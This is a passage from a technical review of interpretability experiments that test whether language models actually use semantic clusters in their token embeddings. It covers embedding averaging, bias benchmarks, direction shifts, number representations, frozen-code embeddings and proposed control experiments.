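MNLI, RTE and CB all test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The gain on RTE comes from five examples and the loss on CB from about two, so neither means much. The largest gain in the table, on WSC, brings the altered model to the score it would get by always giving the same answer. The unaltered model's score on BoolQ also matches that baseline, so the model probably hadn't learned the task, in which case BoolQ can't show what averaging destroys.

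The larger tasks are better evidence. On MNLI, the altered model got about 216 more examples right, too many to be explained by the choice of test examples. But scores also vary between fine-tuning runs, and Khatir and colleagues give only one score per task. The gain could still be real, because averaging gives a rare word the same starting vector as its more common relatives, so what the model learns about one applies to the others.

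#### What fine-tuning can repair

Fine-tuning normally updates the embedding table along with the other weights. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" may start with the same vector, but they occur in different training examples and get different updates, so their vectors can separate again. Khatir and colleagues don't say whether they kept the table fixed. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, which is enough to separate many common words, but RTE has only about 2,500, so fine-tuning could restore far fewer distinctions there.

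Keeping the table fixed during fine-tuning would stop the vectors from separating, but the later layers could still adapt to the new vectors. Researchers have even trained models from scratch on fixed token codes that carry no meaning. A good score after fine-tuning therefore shows what the model can learn to do with the altered table, not what the original model did with the original one.

#### Which communities?

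The result also depends heavily on k, which neither Khatir and colleagues nor Khatir and Reddy, in the first version, give for this experiment. At k = 100, the whole vocabulary would share eight vectors. At k = 6, it would have 8,626 different vectors, or 29% of the original number, and most of the merged tokens would be forms of the same word. A model can usually tell whether one sentence follows from another without distinguishing "horse" from "horses".

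Merging a broader category should hurt performance more. If all the weekdays had the same vector, "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Wednesday" would be identical inputs, so the model could not detect that they conflict. It would be surprising if the MNLI score stayed high after such merges with the embedding table fixed. The most likely explanations for the reported score are that the groups were small or that fine-tuning separated their members again.

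*Tomato, Tomahto, Tomate* (2024) describes a similar experiment on multilingual models and does report how much it merged. It groups subwords by the similarity of their embeddings and gives each group one shared vector. With 5% as many vectors as the original vocabulary, the models kept 90% of their effectiveness on classification tasks. For ALBERT, 5% would be 1,500 vectors, between the numbers of communities at k = 50 and k = 25. So a model can do without many distinctions between similar tokens, but losing them makes it less effective, which ALBERT's scores don't show.

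#### The missing random groups

Khatir and colleagues don't report averaging over random groups. This is the most important missing control, because fine-tuning might repair the effects of random averaging just as well. If it did, the good scores would not depend on the communities.

*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, includes a control of this kind. It replaces the map from tokens to clusters with a random one and freezes it, as it did the original. If the communities differ greatly in size, it would be better to shuffle the existing labels among tokens of similar frequency, because this preserves their number and sizes.

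If the communities did much better than random groups with the embedding table fixed, we could conclude that a fine-tuned ALBERT can work from community membership, but not that the original ALBERT does. Khatir and colleagues make a narrower claim than that the model uses the communities. They say that these benchmarks don't require the detailed information that averaging removes, and that the experiment doesn't prove that knowledge is separate from reasoning.

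### Replacing the vectors of Indian and Pakistani names

In a second experiment, Khatir and colleagues tried to reduce ethnic bias by changing the communities of Indian and Pakistani names, which include "Sharma". They combined the communities, calculated the mean and standard deviation of their vectors, and replaced each vector with a random draw from a Gaussian with the same mean and 0.7 times the standard deviation.

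To measure bias, Khatir and colleagues used the nationality part of the question-answering benchmark described in *BBQ* (2021). The benchmark has 58,492 examples, built from templates with two slots for labels such as nationalities. Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and "unknown". The nationality part has 3,080 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024). Khatir's team replaced the questions with statements containing a blank for the model to fill.

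They reported these fairness scores, where higher means less bias:

| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT-xxl | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| T5-3B | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| T5-11B | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The scores in each row add up to 1 because they come from a direct comparison. For each item, Khatir and colleagues checked which of the two models was more likely to give the biased answer. A score of 0.74 means that the altered model looked less biased on 74% of the items, perhaps by a tiny margin each time. It doesn't mean that the model became almost three times as fair. Khatir and colleagues describe the difference of 44 to 52 percentage points between the scores as a 44–52% reduction in bias, but the scores don't measure how much the bias fell.

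*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes the benchmark's usual measures, including accuracy and a bias score from −100 to +100. These rate each model separately, so they could show how biased each one is.

#### Choosing items that the original model failed

Khatir and colleagues also removed every item on which the original model passed the fairness test. Because of regression to the mean, this gives the altered model an advantage even if the two models are equally biased. The original model may have failed an item partly because of chance features of its vectors, which a different model is unlikely to share.

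We can work out the size of the advantage. Suppose each model has a bias score on each item, which is positive if the model favours the stereotyped answer. Make three assumptions:

1. Both models' scores have the same distribution, centred on zero, so that each model fails half the items.
2. The two scores for an item are independent.
3. The score that decides which items to keep is also the score used in the comparison.

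The original model's score is positive on every remaining item. The altered model's score is negative, and therefore lower, half the time. The other half, both scores are positive and each model is equally likely to have the lower one. The altered model therefore looks less biased on 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% of the items. Two equally biased models would get fairness scores of 0.25 and 0.75, close to the reported averages of 0.265 and 0.735.

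The match is striking, but the second assumption is probably false. The two models read the same items, and apart from the names and any fine-tuning they have the same weights. An item that draws a biased answer from one will often do so from the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ, the altered model's expected share is 1/2 + arccos(ρ)/2π:

| Correlation between the models' scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
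|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which the altered model looks less biased | 75% | 67% | 60% | 55% |

If the correlation were 0.8, selection alone would explain 60%, and the rest of the reported advantage might be real. The expected share also depends on the first assumption. If the original model fails a share p of all items and the scores are independent, the altered model's expected share is 1 − p/2. That is 90% if the original fails a fifth of the items and 60% if it fails four fifths. Khatir and colleagues report neither p nor the correlation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, is real.

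They could settle much of this with the data they already have. They could run the comparison in reverse, keeping only items that the altered model fails. If the models are equally biased, the original should now look fairer by about the same margin. They could also compare the models on all the items.

#### What the experiment could show about groups

Even a real improvement would be weak evidence that the models use the groups, because the new vectors have the same mean as the old ones. They therefore keep whatever Indian and Pakistani names have in common on average. If a model's bias depended on that shared part, most of the bias should remain after the change. A large drop would suggest that the bias depended on how individual names differ from the mean, or that the random vectors reduced it by damaging the model in general.

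General damage to the model is a serious possibility, since an unfamiliar vector may lower the probability of every answer, including the stereotyped one. Comparing the stereotyped answer's probability with those of the alternatives would help to rule this out, as would altering an equal number of unrelated tokens. It would also help to know how many items contain an altered name, because the new name vectors can't affect the answer to a nationality item that has "Indian" in the slot instead of "Sharma".

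Khatir and colleagues also fine-tuned both versions for five epochs (passes through the training data) to label parts of speech. Accuracy was 0.91–0.94 for the original models and 0.91–0.93 for the altered ones. The two versions gave the same label 90–94% of the time, which Khatir and colleagues treat as a sign that the names kept their grammatical role.

For ALBERT-base, both versions had an accuracy of 0.91. Even if their errors were independent, both would be right on about 83% of words, so agreement of 90% is not especially high. The right comparison would be two copies of the original model fine-tuned with different seeds. A model can also often recognise a name from the words around it, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the name's embedding.

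A better version of the experiment would add the same vector to the embedding of every Indian and Pakistani name, so that their average matches that of American names, and then test the model without fine-tuning. If stereotyped answers became less common, and equally large shifts in other directions did not have this effect, the bias would probably depend on the group.

### Moving single words along a direction

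Kozlowski and colleagues changed one row of the embedding table at a time in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They did no fine-tuning and left all the other weights alone, so any change in the answers must come from how the existing model responds to the new vector.

They defined 28 directions, such as the one from "cruel" to "kind". For each direction, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. They then moved the embedding of each of 301 words along each direction by 0.35 times the embedding's length, and scaled the result back to the original length. If the direction is at right angles to the embedding, this rotates the embedding by about 19 degrees, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original.

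To measure the effect, they asked the model which of two opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", it associated more with the word. They recorded the probability of each answer and averaged these probabilities over the ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the two options.

Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made it seem kinder. Across all pairs of directions, side effects like this were roughly proportional to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models, but the pattern was still clear.

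We would expect this if the model uses a word's position along each direction. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word's vector along the first by 35% of its length also moves it along the second by about 10% of its length (0.35 × 0.3). Pairs of directions at nearly right angles serve as a control, because the word's vector changes just as much but the side effects are close to zero. The results are therefore hard to explain as general damage from moving a vector.

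This is good evidence that the models use directions, but every token in the vocabulary has a position along a direction. "Winter" and "thief" both have a position on the direction from kind to cruel, although they would probably belong to different communities.

The moved words probably also stayed in their original communities. Suppose "winter" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "summer", and the direction of the move is at right angles to "summer". After the move, the similarity is still 0.47. The answers changed anyway, which suggests that a word's position within its community affects the model's answers. Those answers could vary smoothly with position everywhere, with no special change at the boundaries between Louvain communities. Testing for a change at the boundaries would require moving words much further, in small steps, from one community into another.

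### Number embeddings and arithmetic

The most detailed evidence that models use structure in their embeddings comes from arithmetic and concerns periodic features, whose values rise and fall at regular intervals as numbers increase. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it groups numbers by their last digit. A feature with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

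These groups are very different from ALBERT's number communities, which mostly follow the hundreds. For example, 7 and 107 share a last digit but belong to different communities. A neighbour graph could therefore miss groups that a model uses and find groups that the model ignores.

#### Removing the periodic features

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found strong features with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL. When they divided GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters with k-means, the clusters reflected both the size of the numbers and whether they were multiples of 10.

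The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.74% accuracy. They then filtered different periods out of the outputs of the model's attention layers and of its MLP layers, which process each position separately. They counted periods of about 10 or less as short.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
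| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors suggest that the long periods give the rough size of the sum and the short periods give its exact digits. Without long periods in the MLP layers, the model often got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without short periods in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

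This shows that the model uses periodic features inside its layers, but the filters didn't change the embedding table. To test the role of the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random weights, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it GPT-2's pretrained token embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

The pretrained embeddings contain something useful for learning to add. But they differ from random ones in many ways, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic features. One control would be to shuffle the pretrained vectors among the numbers, which would keep the same vectors but destroy the periodic pattern.

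#### Editing the number embeddings directly

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) edited the embedding table of a trained model in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They first trained a probe to read a number's value from its embedding, assuming a wave-like pattern. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They then adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, leaving all other weights unchanged. The model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions involving the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications.

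This is close to an ideal test of the use claim, although it tests a wave-like pattern instead of communities. The edits followed the pattern of the other numbers, and the existing model did better as a result. But four tokens are very few, and the researchers don't report moving them equally far in other directions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is also tied, so the edits changed both how it read these numbers and how it scored them as answers, and some test problems had one of the four numbers as the answer.

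The pattern isn't necessary for arithmetic, either. The number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B show little of it, but the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions. This model is an exception, though. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports the pattern throughout the layers of six models from three families.

#### The same pattern without the same use

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including GloVe. The peaks also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so a periodic pattern in the embeddings can come from frequency alone.

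They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern, but its embeddings were much less useful for predicting a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 85 with the transformer's embeddings and near 0 with the LSTM's. In the LSTM, each group of numbers with the same last digit had a distinct average embedding, but individual numbers varied so much around these averages that the groups overlapped.

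The centres of two communities are averages, so they can be far apart even if their members overlap in the same directions. Fu and colleagues showed that a classifier can recover the last digit, but not that the model uses it. The closest they come to showing use is an experiment in which a transformer trained on normal text later learned to add long numbers faster than one trained on text whose numbers had been replaced at random.

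#### Months that become numbers

Arithmetic on months shows most clearly that a visible group can differ from the structure a model computes with. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

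They mainly used patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied the relevant part from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such answers made up over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer "February". Two questions with the same answer produced different numbers, such as 3 and 15 when both answers were March, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sums to months.

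The timing is also evidence against the model using the circle to add. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle of months becomes reliably detectable at the position where it forms its answer only at layers 22–25. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They could also change the model's answers about months by adjusting periodic features found in plain addition, although they had to make the features ten times as strong.

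This fits earlier work on plain addition. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), GPT-J represents each number as a helix, which combines the number's size with periodic features. Its middle layers combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

The addition therefore depends on "August" being the eighth month, a property it shares with the number 8 but not with "September". The model might still use the group of months in other steps. The group might help it answer "February" instead of "2" or "Tuesday", although the word "month" in the question could be enough. The circle might also help it convert "August" to 8 before adding. So researchers have to test each step of each task separately to find out whether the model uses the group.

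### A protocol without fine-tuning

Drawing on these experiments, a researcher can test directly whether a model uses communities by changing the input embeddings and freezing every other weight, so the model can't adapt. In a tied model, the researcher should keep the original embedding table for scoring outputs and change a separate copy used for reading inputs.

The test also needs both category questions and individual questions. For "Paris", a category question might ask whether it is a city, a person or a day of the week, and an individual question might ask which country it is the capital of. The surrounding text should contain as few clues as possible, since "She flew to Paris" already suggests a place. If the model uses the groups, changing a token's group should mainly affect the model's answers to category questions.

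#### Swapping tokens

The simplest change is to swap two rows of the embedding table, so that the model reads "Tuesday" where the text has "Wednesday". *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* predicts that swapping tokens within a cluster should keep a sentence grammatical and often preserve its meaning, but doesn't test this. "May" is a good test case. In that paper, it is in the cluster of months but has a link to "can", because it is also a verb. Swapping it with "April" should do little harm in a date and a lot in "You may leave".

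Swaps between groups will almost certainly do more damage than swaps within them, because tokens in different groups are usually further apart. A fair comparison uses pairs at the same distance. Suppose two tokens in one group have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and so do two tokens from neighbouring groups. If swapping the second pair has a larger effect, that would suggest the boundary between the groups matters.

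ALBERT's chain of numbers, which the algorithm broke between 262 and 263, would be a good place to try this. If swapping 262 and 263 has no more effect than swapping 240 and 241, the model probably doesn't use that boundary. The test would need many such pairs, because any two numbers can differ in ways unrelated to the boundary.

#### Moving a token to another group

A more precise test changes the group average and keeps the remainder. If token x is in group A, its new vector is

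e′(x) = e(x) + t(c_B − c_A)

where c_A and c_B are the averages of groups A and B. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the token has the average of B and its own remainder. The researcher raises t in steps of 0.1 and restores the vector's original length after each step.

Suppose A is a group of cities and B is a group of first names. If the model uses the groups, it should start to treat "Rome", "Madrid" and the other cities as names, with a similar change for each. A sudden change at about the same point for every city would suggest that the model treats the groups as distinct. A gradual change could be explained equally well by the model using directions, as in the experiments with "winter". The averages should come from half of each group and the test words from the other half, so that no word helps to define its own shift.

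#### Averaging without retraining

The researcher can also repeat the averaging experiment on the frozen model. If all cities get the same vector, the model should no longer be able to answer which country Paris is in, but it should still classify "Paris" as a city if it uses the group. Repeating this at each k would show how much detail each kind of question requires.

#### Matching the random groups

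Random groups should match the real ones in size and token frequency, but matching how far averaging moves each token takes more care. For example, in a real group of ten tokens whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 with one another, each token lies about 0.73 from the group's average. In a random group of ten unrelated tokens, the distance is about 0.95. Averaging over random groups would therefore do more damage simply because it moves the tokens further.

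One solution is to move the tokens in random groups only 77% of the way to their average, which makes the distances equal. But this gives the random groups an advantage, because their tokens keep some of their differences. It is best to report both versions. If the real groups still preserve category answers better than random groups moved only partway, the result is convincing.

Shifts between groups have the opposite problem, because the random shift is too short. With the same figures, the averages of two unrelated real groups are about 0.96 apart, and those of two random groups only about 0.45, so the random shift has to be made about 2.1 times as long to match the real one. A third control moves each token the same distance as the real shift, but in a random direction drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the embedding table. This shows how much damage any move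 of that size would do.

#### Reading the results

| Result | What it suggests about use |
|---|---|
| Crossing a boundary changes category answers more than an equally large move within a group | Supports use of that boundary |
| One shift between groups has the same effect on nearly all members, and matched random shifts don't | Supports use of the shared group average, but not necessarily of a sharp boundary |
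| Effects depend on distance and direction, with no extra effect at boundaries | Supports use of position and counts against use of the communities |
| Averages of real groups preserve category answers no better than matched random ones | Counts against use of the groups for that task |
| No change to the embeddings affects the answers | Uninformative, because the model may be relying on the context |

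To rule out the last case, the researcher should include changes that are bound to affect the model's answer, such as replacing "Paris" with "Tuesday" in a question about capitals. The researcher should also treat the number of groups, not the number of prompts, as the sample size, because a thousand prompts about cities and names are still evidence about only two groups.

A negative result applies only to the tasks and groups tested. A model might not use the group of months for addition but still use it to predict which word can follow "in early". If tests of several groups give negative results across a wide range of category questions, and the positive controls work, it is reasonable to conclude that the model doesn't use those groups, however closely they match human categories.

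## Training models whose token embeddings carry no meaning

The interventions so far alter embeddings that a model has already learned to use. Another approach is to train a model from scratch with fixed input embeddings that contain no semantic groups. If it does as well as an ordinary model, then a model doesn't need such groups in its input embeddings to perform well, although an ordinary model might still use the ones it has.

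### Embeddings made from pictures of characters

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made each token's embedding from a picture of its characters. The method draws the token as a black-and-white bitmap, stretches or squeezes it into a fixed square, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and lists the pixels as a vector. It then projects these vectors onto the directions in which they vary most and scales each one to length 1. Training changes the rest of the model but not these vectors.

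The resulting embeddings cluster mostly by token length, because squeezing more characters into the square makes the picture denser. The clusters don't even group forms of the same word well. The letters of "horse" and "horses" don't line up after resizing, so "horse" is probably closer to "house" than to its plural.

The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and learned from about 9 billion tokens. A 0.5-billion-parameter model for English and Russian had nearly the same loss curve as a matching model with learned embeddings. But a smaller model trained 5 to 10 times more slowly when Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black-and-white noise. Real pictures may have helped because they contain some information about spelling. The fixed codes in Bochkov's later studies caused no such slowdown, though, so a lack of meaning can't fully explain it.

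### MMLU scores below chance

Bochkov's most surprising result was on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and the one with learned embeddings scored 11.37%. Bochkov attributes the gap to "representational interference", meaning that a learned table has to represent both what a token looks like and what it means, and the two tasks interfere with each other.

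However, guessing would give 25%, and because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, a model that guesses should nearly always score between 24% and 26%. A score of 11.37% is far too low to come from ignorance alone. The preprint doesn't give the scoring method, but the models may often have failed to produce a usable answer and been marked wrong. A model that guessed on 45% of the questions and gave no usable answer to the rest would score about 11%, while one that guessed on 89% would score about 22%. The gap between the models' scores could therefore reflect how often each one answered in the right format.

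Other results also count against Bochkov's explanation. Bochkov's *nemo_bvv_ru*, a 0.4-billion-parameter model with frozen embeddings and a different tokenizer, scored only 8.80%, so freezing the embeddings doesn't reliably raise the score. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, the frozen model in the main comparison (*best_bvv_ru*) scored 20.1%, and its counterpart with learned embeddings (*best_bvv_unfrozen_ru*) scored 18.79%. Both did about as well as guessing, even though the training data included questions from this benchmark.

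Bochkov's 2026 studies used a standard evaluation program that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four options, so every question gets an answer. All the models scored between about 24% and 27% on MMLU, and neither kind of embedding had a consistent advantage. These scores come from different models, so they don't directly explain the 2025 scores, but they don't support interference.

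### A fixed binary code for each token

The 2026 studies replace the pictures with the token's ID written in binary. Sixteen binary digits (bits) can distinguish 65,536 tokens. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives the example of the letter "A", which is token 65. Since 65 = 1 + 64, its code has a 1 in the first and seventh places, counting from the smallest bit, and 0 in the other fourteen.

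The model's layers take a much wider vector, so Bochkov repeats the code. A model of width 2,048 uses 128 copies of the same 16 bits. The repetition adds no information, and all the input vectors still lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions. The squared distance between two tokens is 128 times the number of bits in which their codes differ, so a neighbour graph of these vectors would link tokens whose IDs differ in a single bit, such as 65 and 64, or 65 and 32,833.

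The codes still carry some information about the tokens. The tokenizer in the example uses Unicode's numbers for single characters, and in Unicode "A" and "a" differ in one bit. Byte-pair encoding usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so the highest bits can show roughly how common a token is. To test whether the numbering matters, Bochkov also trained models on scrambled codes. In the larger study, each new bit records whether a fixed selection of at least four old bits contains an odd number of ones. Every token still has its own code, but two tokens that differed in one bit now differ in at least four.

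Both 2026 studies removed semantic groups only from the input table. They kept the usual output matrix, separate from the input and fully trained, so the models still learned one vector per token. Those output vectors may well form semantic groups, since learning to predict tokens from their contexts is enough to produce such groups.

### How well the fixed-code models did

The smaller study, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on about 17 billion tokens, with three random seeds for each kind of input. Average perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 2.44 with learned embeddings, 2.36 with ordinary codes and 2.39 with scrambled codes. Perplexity varied by almost 5% between seeds of the same model, so these differences are too small to show that any kind of input is better than the others.

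*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) is the larger and more informative study. Bochkov trained five models on 100 billion next-token predictions each. The models had 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. One had learned embeddings, and the other four had fixed codes: one used ordinary codes, one used scrambled codes, one used ordinary codes and had an extra layer, and one used codes rescaled to the typical starting length of a learned embedding.

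The table shows accuracy in percent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a description. In PIQA, it chooses which of two solutions to a practical problem makes sense. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Learned | Ordinary codes | Scrambled | Extra layer | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
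| PIQA | 50 | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |
| MMLU (no examples given) | 25 | 25.32 | 25.88 | 26.11 | 25.13 | 24.74 |

On the first three benchmarks, the fixed-code models kept between 81% and 95% of the learned model's advantage over guessing. The scrambled codes did about as well as the ordinary ones, so any hints in the token numbers probably contributed little. MMLU can't show what the fixed-code models lost, because none of the models had learned to answer its questions.

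The learned model's lead on HellaSwag and LAMBADA is too large to come from the choice of test questions. Even over the best fixed-code model, the lead is about six standard errors on HellaSwag and three on LAMBADA, though less than one on PIQA. Bochkov trained each large model only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The learned model's lead also looks larger when measured by the training needed to reach a given score. After 48 billion predictions, it had reached 54.24% on HellaSwag, more than any fixed-code model reached after 100 billion.

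Token length might be part of the reason learned embeddings helped in the larger study but not in the smaller one. In Bochkov's 2025 comparison, a tokenizer with 65,536 tokens, apparently of the same design as the smaller study's, averaged 1.74 characters per token in English, against 4.07 for GPT-2's. If most words are split into several tokens, a single embedding can't contain much of a word's meaning, and keeping it fixed during training loses little. The larger study's tokenizer, from the SmolLM2 family of open models, keeps many more words whole. But that study's models were also larger and trained for far longer, so this explanation is only a guess.

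All these results come from one researcher. Bochkov cites earlier work on frozen embeddings by Kocmi and Bojar (2017), Welch and colleagues (2020) and Bogoychev (2021). Takase and Kobayashi's ALONE (2020) builds each word's embedding from a fixed filter for that word and a learned network shared by all words. These studies used parts of the method before, but they don't replicate the larger study.

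### Needing groups and using them

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn a fair amount of language without semantic groups in its input table. They are weaker evidence that such a model can become highly competent. SmolLM2-1.7B, which is about the same size as Bochkov's large models but was trained on 11 trillion tokens, scores 71.43% on HellaSwag and 48.40% on MMLU. The results from the fixed-code models don't show whether the gap to learned embeddings would close or grow with that much training.

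A model may also use a structure that it doesn't need. A model trained on fixed codes can learn another way to tell days from countries during training. An ordinary model's later layers were trained with a table in which "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are close together, and those layers may depend on this structure. If we replaced the ordinary model's embeddings with binary codes after training, it would almost certainly fail, even though a model trained on them from the start works.

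The fixed-code experiments show only that a model can do without a structure in its embeddings, and another model may still use that structure. For example, OLMo 2 32B adds well with little of the wave-like pattern found in number embeddings, yet Llama 3 1B seems to use it. Testing whether a particular model uses its groups of embeddings therefore still requires an intervention on that model.

It would be equally wrong to conclude from the learned model's higher scores that its groups were what helped. A learned table differs from the codes in several other ways:

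- Its vectors can use all 2,048 dimensions instead of 16.
- Training can adjust each token's vector without changing any other token's.
- It adds 100.7 million parameters, about 5.6% of the learned model.
- Its vectors start out much shorter. A code with eight ones has a length of 32 after repetition, while a learned embedding starts at about 0.9.

The last difference accounts for part of the gap. Rescaling the codes added no meaning but raised LAMBADA accuracy by 1.77 points, about a third of the gap between ordinary codes and learned embeddings. The number of parameters seems to matter less. The extra layer restored two thirds of the missing parameters but raised HellaSwag accuracy by less than half a point and LAMBADA accuracy by 0.1 points.

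Bochkov suggests comparing the codes with a learned table that has only 16 numbers per token, which would separate the effect of fixing the vectors from the effect of having so few dimensions. Bochkov also proposes frozen random vectors from a Gaussian distribution. Neither comparison tests the groups themselves. For that, one could take the input table of a finished model, freeze it, and train three new models from scratch:

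1. The first gets the table unchanged.
2. The second gets it with the rows shuffled among tokens of similar frequency in the same community.
3. The third gets it with the rows shuffled among tokens of similar frequency across the whole vocabulary.

All three tables contain the same vectors, so they have the same lengths, dimensions and clusters. In the second, "Tuesday" might have the vector of "Friday", and in the third, the vector of "Norway". If the second model learned almost as well as the first and much better than the third, most of the embeddings' benefit would come from indicating roughly which community a token belongs to. This test needs fairly broad communities, because shuffling one that contains only "horse" and "horses" changes almost nothing.

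### Looking for groups inside a fixed-code model

A fixed-code model may also learn the groups itself. When asked for the capital of Japan, a small model with 16-bit codes answered "Nagano Prefecture", according to the Hugging Face article. Bochkov's *emergent-semantics-model-1024-bit-335m*, which has a fixed string of 1,024 random bits for each token, answered "Takayama". Both answers are wrong but name places in Japan. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that these models can learn what kind of answer a question needs without meaningful input embeddings.

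The early layers have the capacity to rebuild much of what a learned table contains. A linear map can't do this alone, because it represents every token by combining the same 16 vectors, one for each bit. The MLP in the first layer can respond to combinations of bits, so it could treat the codes for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" alike even if those codes have little in common. In the larger study, that MLP has about 50 million parameters, half as many as the learned input table.

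A researcher could feed each token to the model on its own and record its vector after each of the first few layers. In a sentence, the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" could become similar just by taking in information from similar neighbouring words, so the tokens need to be fed in alone. The researcher would then build a neighbour graph at each layer and compare its communities with human categories and with the groups in the model with learned embeddings. The same network before training is a good null model, since its groups can only come from the token codes and the architecture.

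Bochkov has released the models with learned embeddings, ordinary codes and scrambled codes from the larger study, so a first version needs no new training. Bochkov's *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, a collection of smaller models, includes models with random codes of 64 to 1,024 bits and a matching model with learned embeddings. The larger models are better for finding categories of whole words because their vocabulary contains more whole words.

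If "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are far apart in the codes but close together after the first or second layer, and the same happens with scrambled codes, training has recreated the group in those layers. Moving a token from one such group to another and checking whether the model's answers change would test whether it uses the groups. If the early layers contain no such groups but the model still answers category questions correctly, it doesn't need groups of individual tokens there either.

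## Following the groups into the model's later layers

A model with fixed codes may build groups in its early layers. An ordinary model already has groups in its embedding table but may lose them in later layers. As the layers add context, a group can dissolve, leaving "Tuesday" no closer to "Wednesday" than to any other word. It can also split, with "May" in dates separating from "May" at the start of a question. Or it can stay visible even though the later layers don't use it.

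### How context changes a group

In most models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The embedding of "Tuesday" therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a group can persist through many layers just because no layer removed it. But the added outputs can grow large enough to account for most of the distance between vectors.

To measure these additions, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They averaged each word's vectors in each role and split the averages into four parts:

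M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is the part shared across word i's roles, β(c) is the part shared by all words in role c, and γ(i, c) is the part specific to word i in role c. Membership in a group from the embedding table depends only on the token, so the group can appear only in α.

In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, γ made up less than 1% of the last three parts combined at the embedding layer. It grew to between 5% and 24% in later layers, depending on the model and on whether the roles were noun and verb or subject and object. α accounted for only 19–38% of all the variation between occurrences, while 56–72% was specific to the context. Distances between occurrences therefore mostly reflect context, so a clustering algorithm may fail to group the months together even if the model still represents "March" as a month.

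A classifier can easily detect a distinction that accounts for only a small share of the variation. Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average and the shared difference between nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B, and a classifier they trained could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy. So if clustering fails to find a group, it is worth training a classifier on half of the group's members and testing it on the other half.

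A group can also be visible in the vectors without affecting the model's answer. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which month comes a given number of months after another. At each layer, they shifted the starting month's vector towards another month by adding the difference between the two months' average vectors. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, this changed the answer to match the new month. In the last third, they had to shift the vector at the final position, where the model forms its answer.

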